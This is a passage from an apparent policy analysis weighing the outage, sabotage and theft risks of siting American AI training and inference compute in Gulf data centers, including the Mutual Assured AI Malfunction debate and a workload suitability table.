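*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage is meant to deter reckless AI projects. It also proposes that governments agree on which projects are dangerous, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely serves consumers. Under this scheme, persuading a Gulf host to disconnect an American site would be one of the mildest forms of sabotage available to Beijing.

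Critics doubt the threat would work as intended. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and buildings much more easily than detect a better algorithm. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits are unclear and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

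Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. They expect this to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that threats can work without precise limits, since no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American power grids would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

The outage formula gives reason to doubt that sabotage could stop progress. To halve the speed of American research, an attacker would have to disable 75 percent of American compute if *a* is 0.5, or about 59 percent if *a* is 0.78. Destroying every American chip in the Gulf would disable a far smaller share. An attack there would make sense only if a crucial run or model depended on the site.

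Most of the other objections are about whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Even if they are correct, an attack on a Gulf site is no less likely, and poor intelligence could make a mistaken attack more likely.

If the chance of sabotage were 10 percent and independent of the host's decision, the chance of an interruption in a Taiwan war would rise from 30 to 37 percent. The average loss on a stuck run would rise from 18 to 22 days, or more if the attack destroyed equipment. Only part of this extra risk comes from building in the Gulf, because a rival willing to sabotage American AI could also attack sites in the United States.

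### Which work suits the Gulf

Brookings argues that the useful question is which workloads can go to which countries, and on what terms. A developer can settle most cases by asking whether it could do without the site for 60 days and whether it could tolerate the theft of everything stored there.

| Work | Survives a 60-day outage? | Could the developer tolerate theft? | Suited to the Gulf? |
|---|---|---|---|
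| Serving released models to nearby users | Yes, with slower service from elsewhere | Usually, if the model is no longer the best | Yes |
| Training that can stop and resume | Yes, with checkpoints in the United States | Depends on the model | Yes, for less sensitive models |
| Small experiments | Yes | Depends on what they reveal | Some |
| Automated research with an unreleased model | Partly | No | No |
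| A decisive training run | No | No | No |
| The only copy of new weights | No | No | Never |

Users get faster answers from a nearby data center. Dubai is about 11,000 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a signal through optical fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip. A user would notice that delay in a spoken conversation. It matters much less when an AI agent works on a task for an hour, so the case for local service is weaker there.

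Developers should not treat all inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one) as low-risk. An automated researcher also runs as inference, and during a takeoff it would probably be the developer's newest and most secret model. Brookings classes both training and inference for research as especially sensitive.

Serving customers from Gulf data centers also frees chips in the United States for research. If the host then shut the site down, the developer could either let those customers wait, without losing research time, or move them onto its American chips and slow its research. Developers should make that choice in advance, since the customers may include governments and hospitals.

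A developer can also use the formula to limit how much of its research compute it puts in the Gulf. If it could accept losing 3 days in a 60-day outage, it could put about 10 percent there if *a* is 0.5, or 6 percent if *a* is 0.78. Stargate UAE at full size, about a twentieth of OpenAI's planned capacity, would fit within either limit. The full five-gigawatt campus would exceed both if OpenAI used all of it.

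Sharing a building adds a risk of theft that these limits do not cover. Lawfare notes that American regulators have few tools overseas and advises companies with frontier AI systems to find out who their neighbors are. At a site run by G42 or Humain, an American tenant should ask who the other tenants are before signing and ask to be notified whenever they change.

### The case for building there anyway

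American companies want Gulf sites partly because building at home is getting harder. The Carnegie Endowment says the largest companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll cited by AGSI. The United States also imported 71 percent of its large power transformers in 2023, and new restrictions on foreign grid equipment could worsen the transformer shortage.

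These obstacles are serious but not absolute. Brookings says the United States still connects new sites to power faster than almost any other country, and companies there are building their own power plants beside data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

If the Gulf provides compute that developers would not otherwise have, the risk of an outage is a weak argument against building there. If a Gulf site increases a developer's compute by a quarter and *a* is 0.5, the developer's research runs about 12 percent faster. If the host shuts the site for 60 days, research slows only to the speed it would have had without the site. Over a year that includes such an outage, the developer still makes about 36 more days of progress than if it had never built in the Gulf.

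If the same chips could have run in Texas instead, the developer gains nothing from the Gulf site and loses about 6 days in the outage. Even extra compute would leave the developer worse off if it led to the theft of a leading model, or if the developer put a decisive run at the site because it had the most chips there.

Supporters also warn that Chinese suppliers will take the market if American companies leave. CNAS recommends continuing to build secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. For now, Chinese companies could not replace large American clusters, but they could do so more easily if Huawei learned to make many more AI chips. The warning is a good reason to sell American computing and models to Gulf customers but a poor reason to train the most advanced models there, because a bank in Riyadh that wants a reliable AI service does not care where the developer trained the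 model.

Washington could also use data centers in allied democracies, rather than the Gulf, for the most sensitive work that does not fit at home. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that democracies approve each other's AI infrastructure faster and work together on its security. Sites in countries such as Canada or Norway would still depend on a foreign government, but one bound to the United States by a defense treaty and much less dependent on trade with China.
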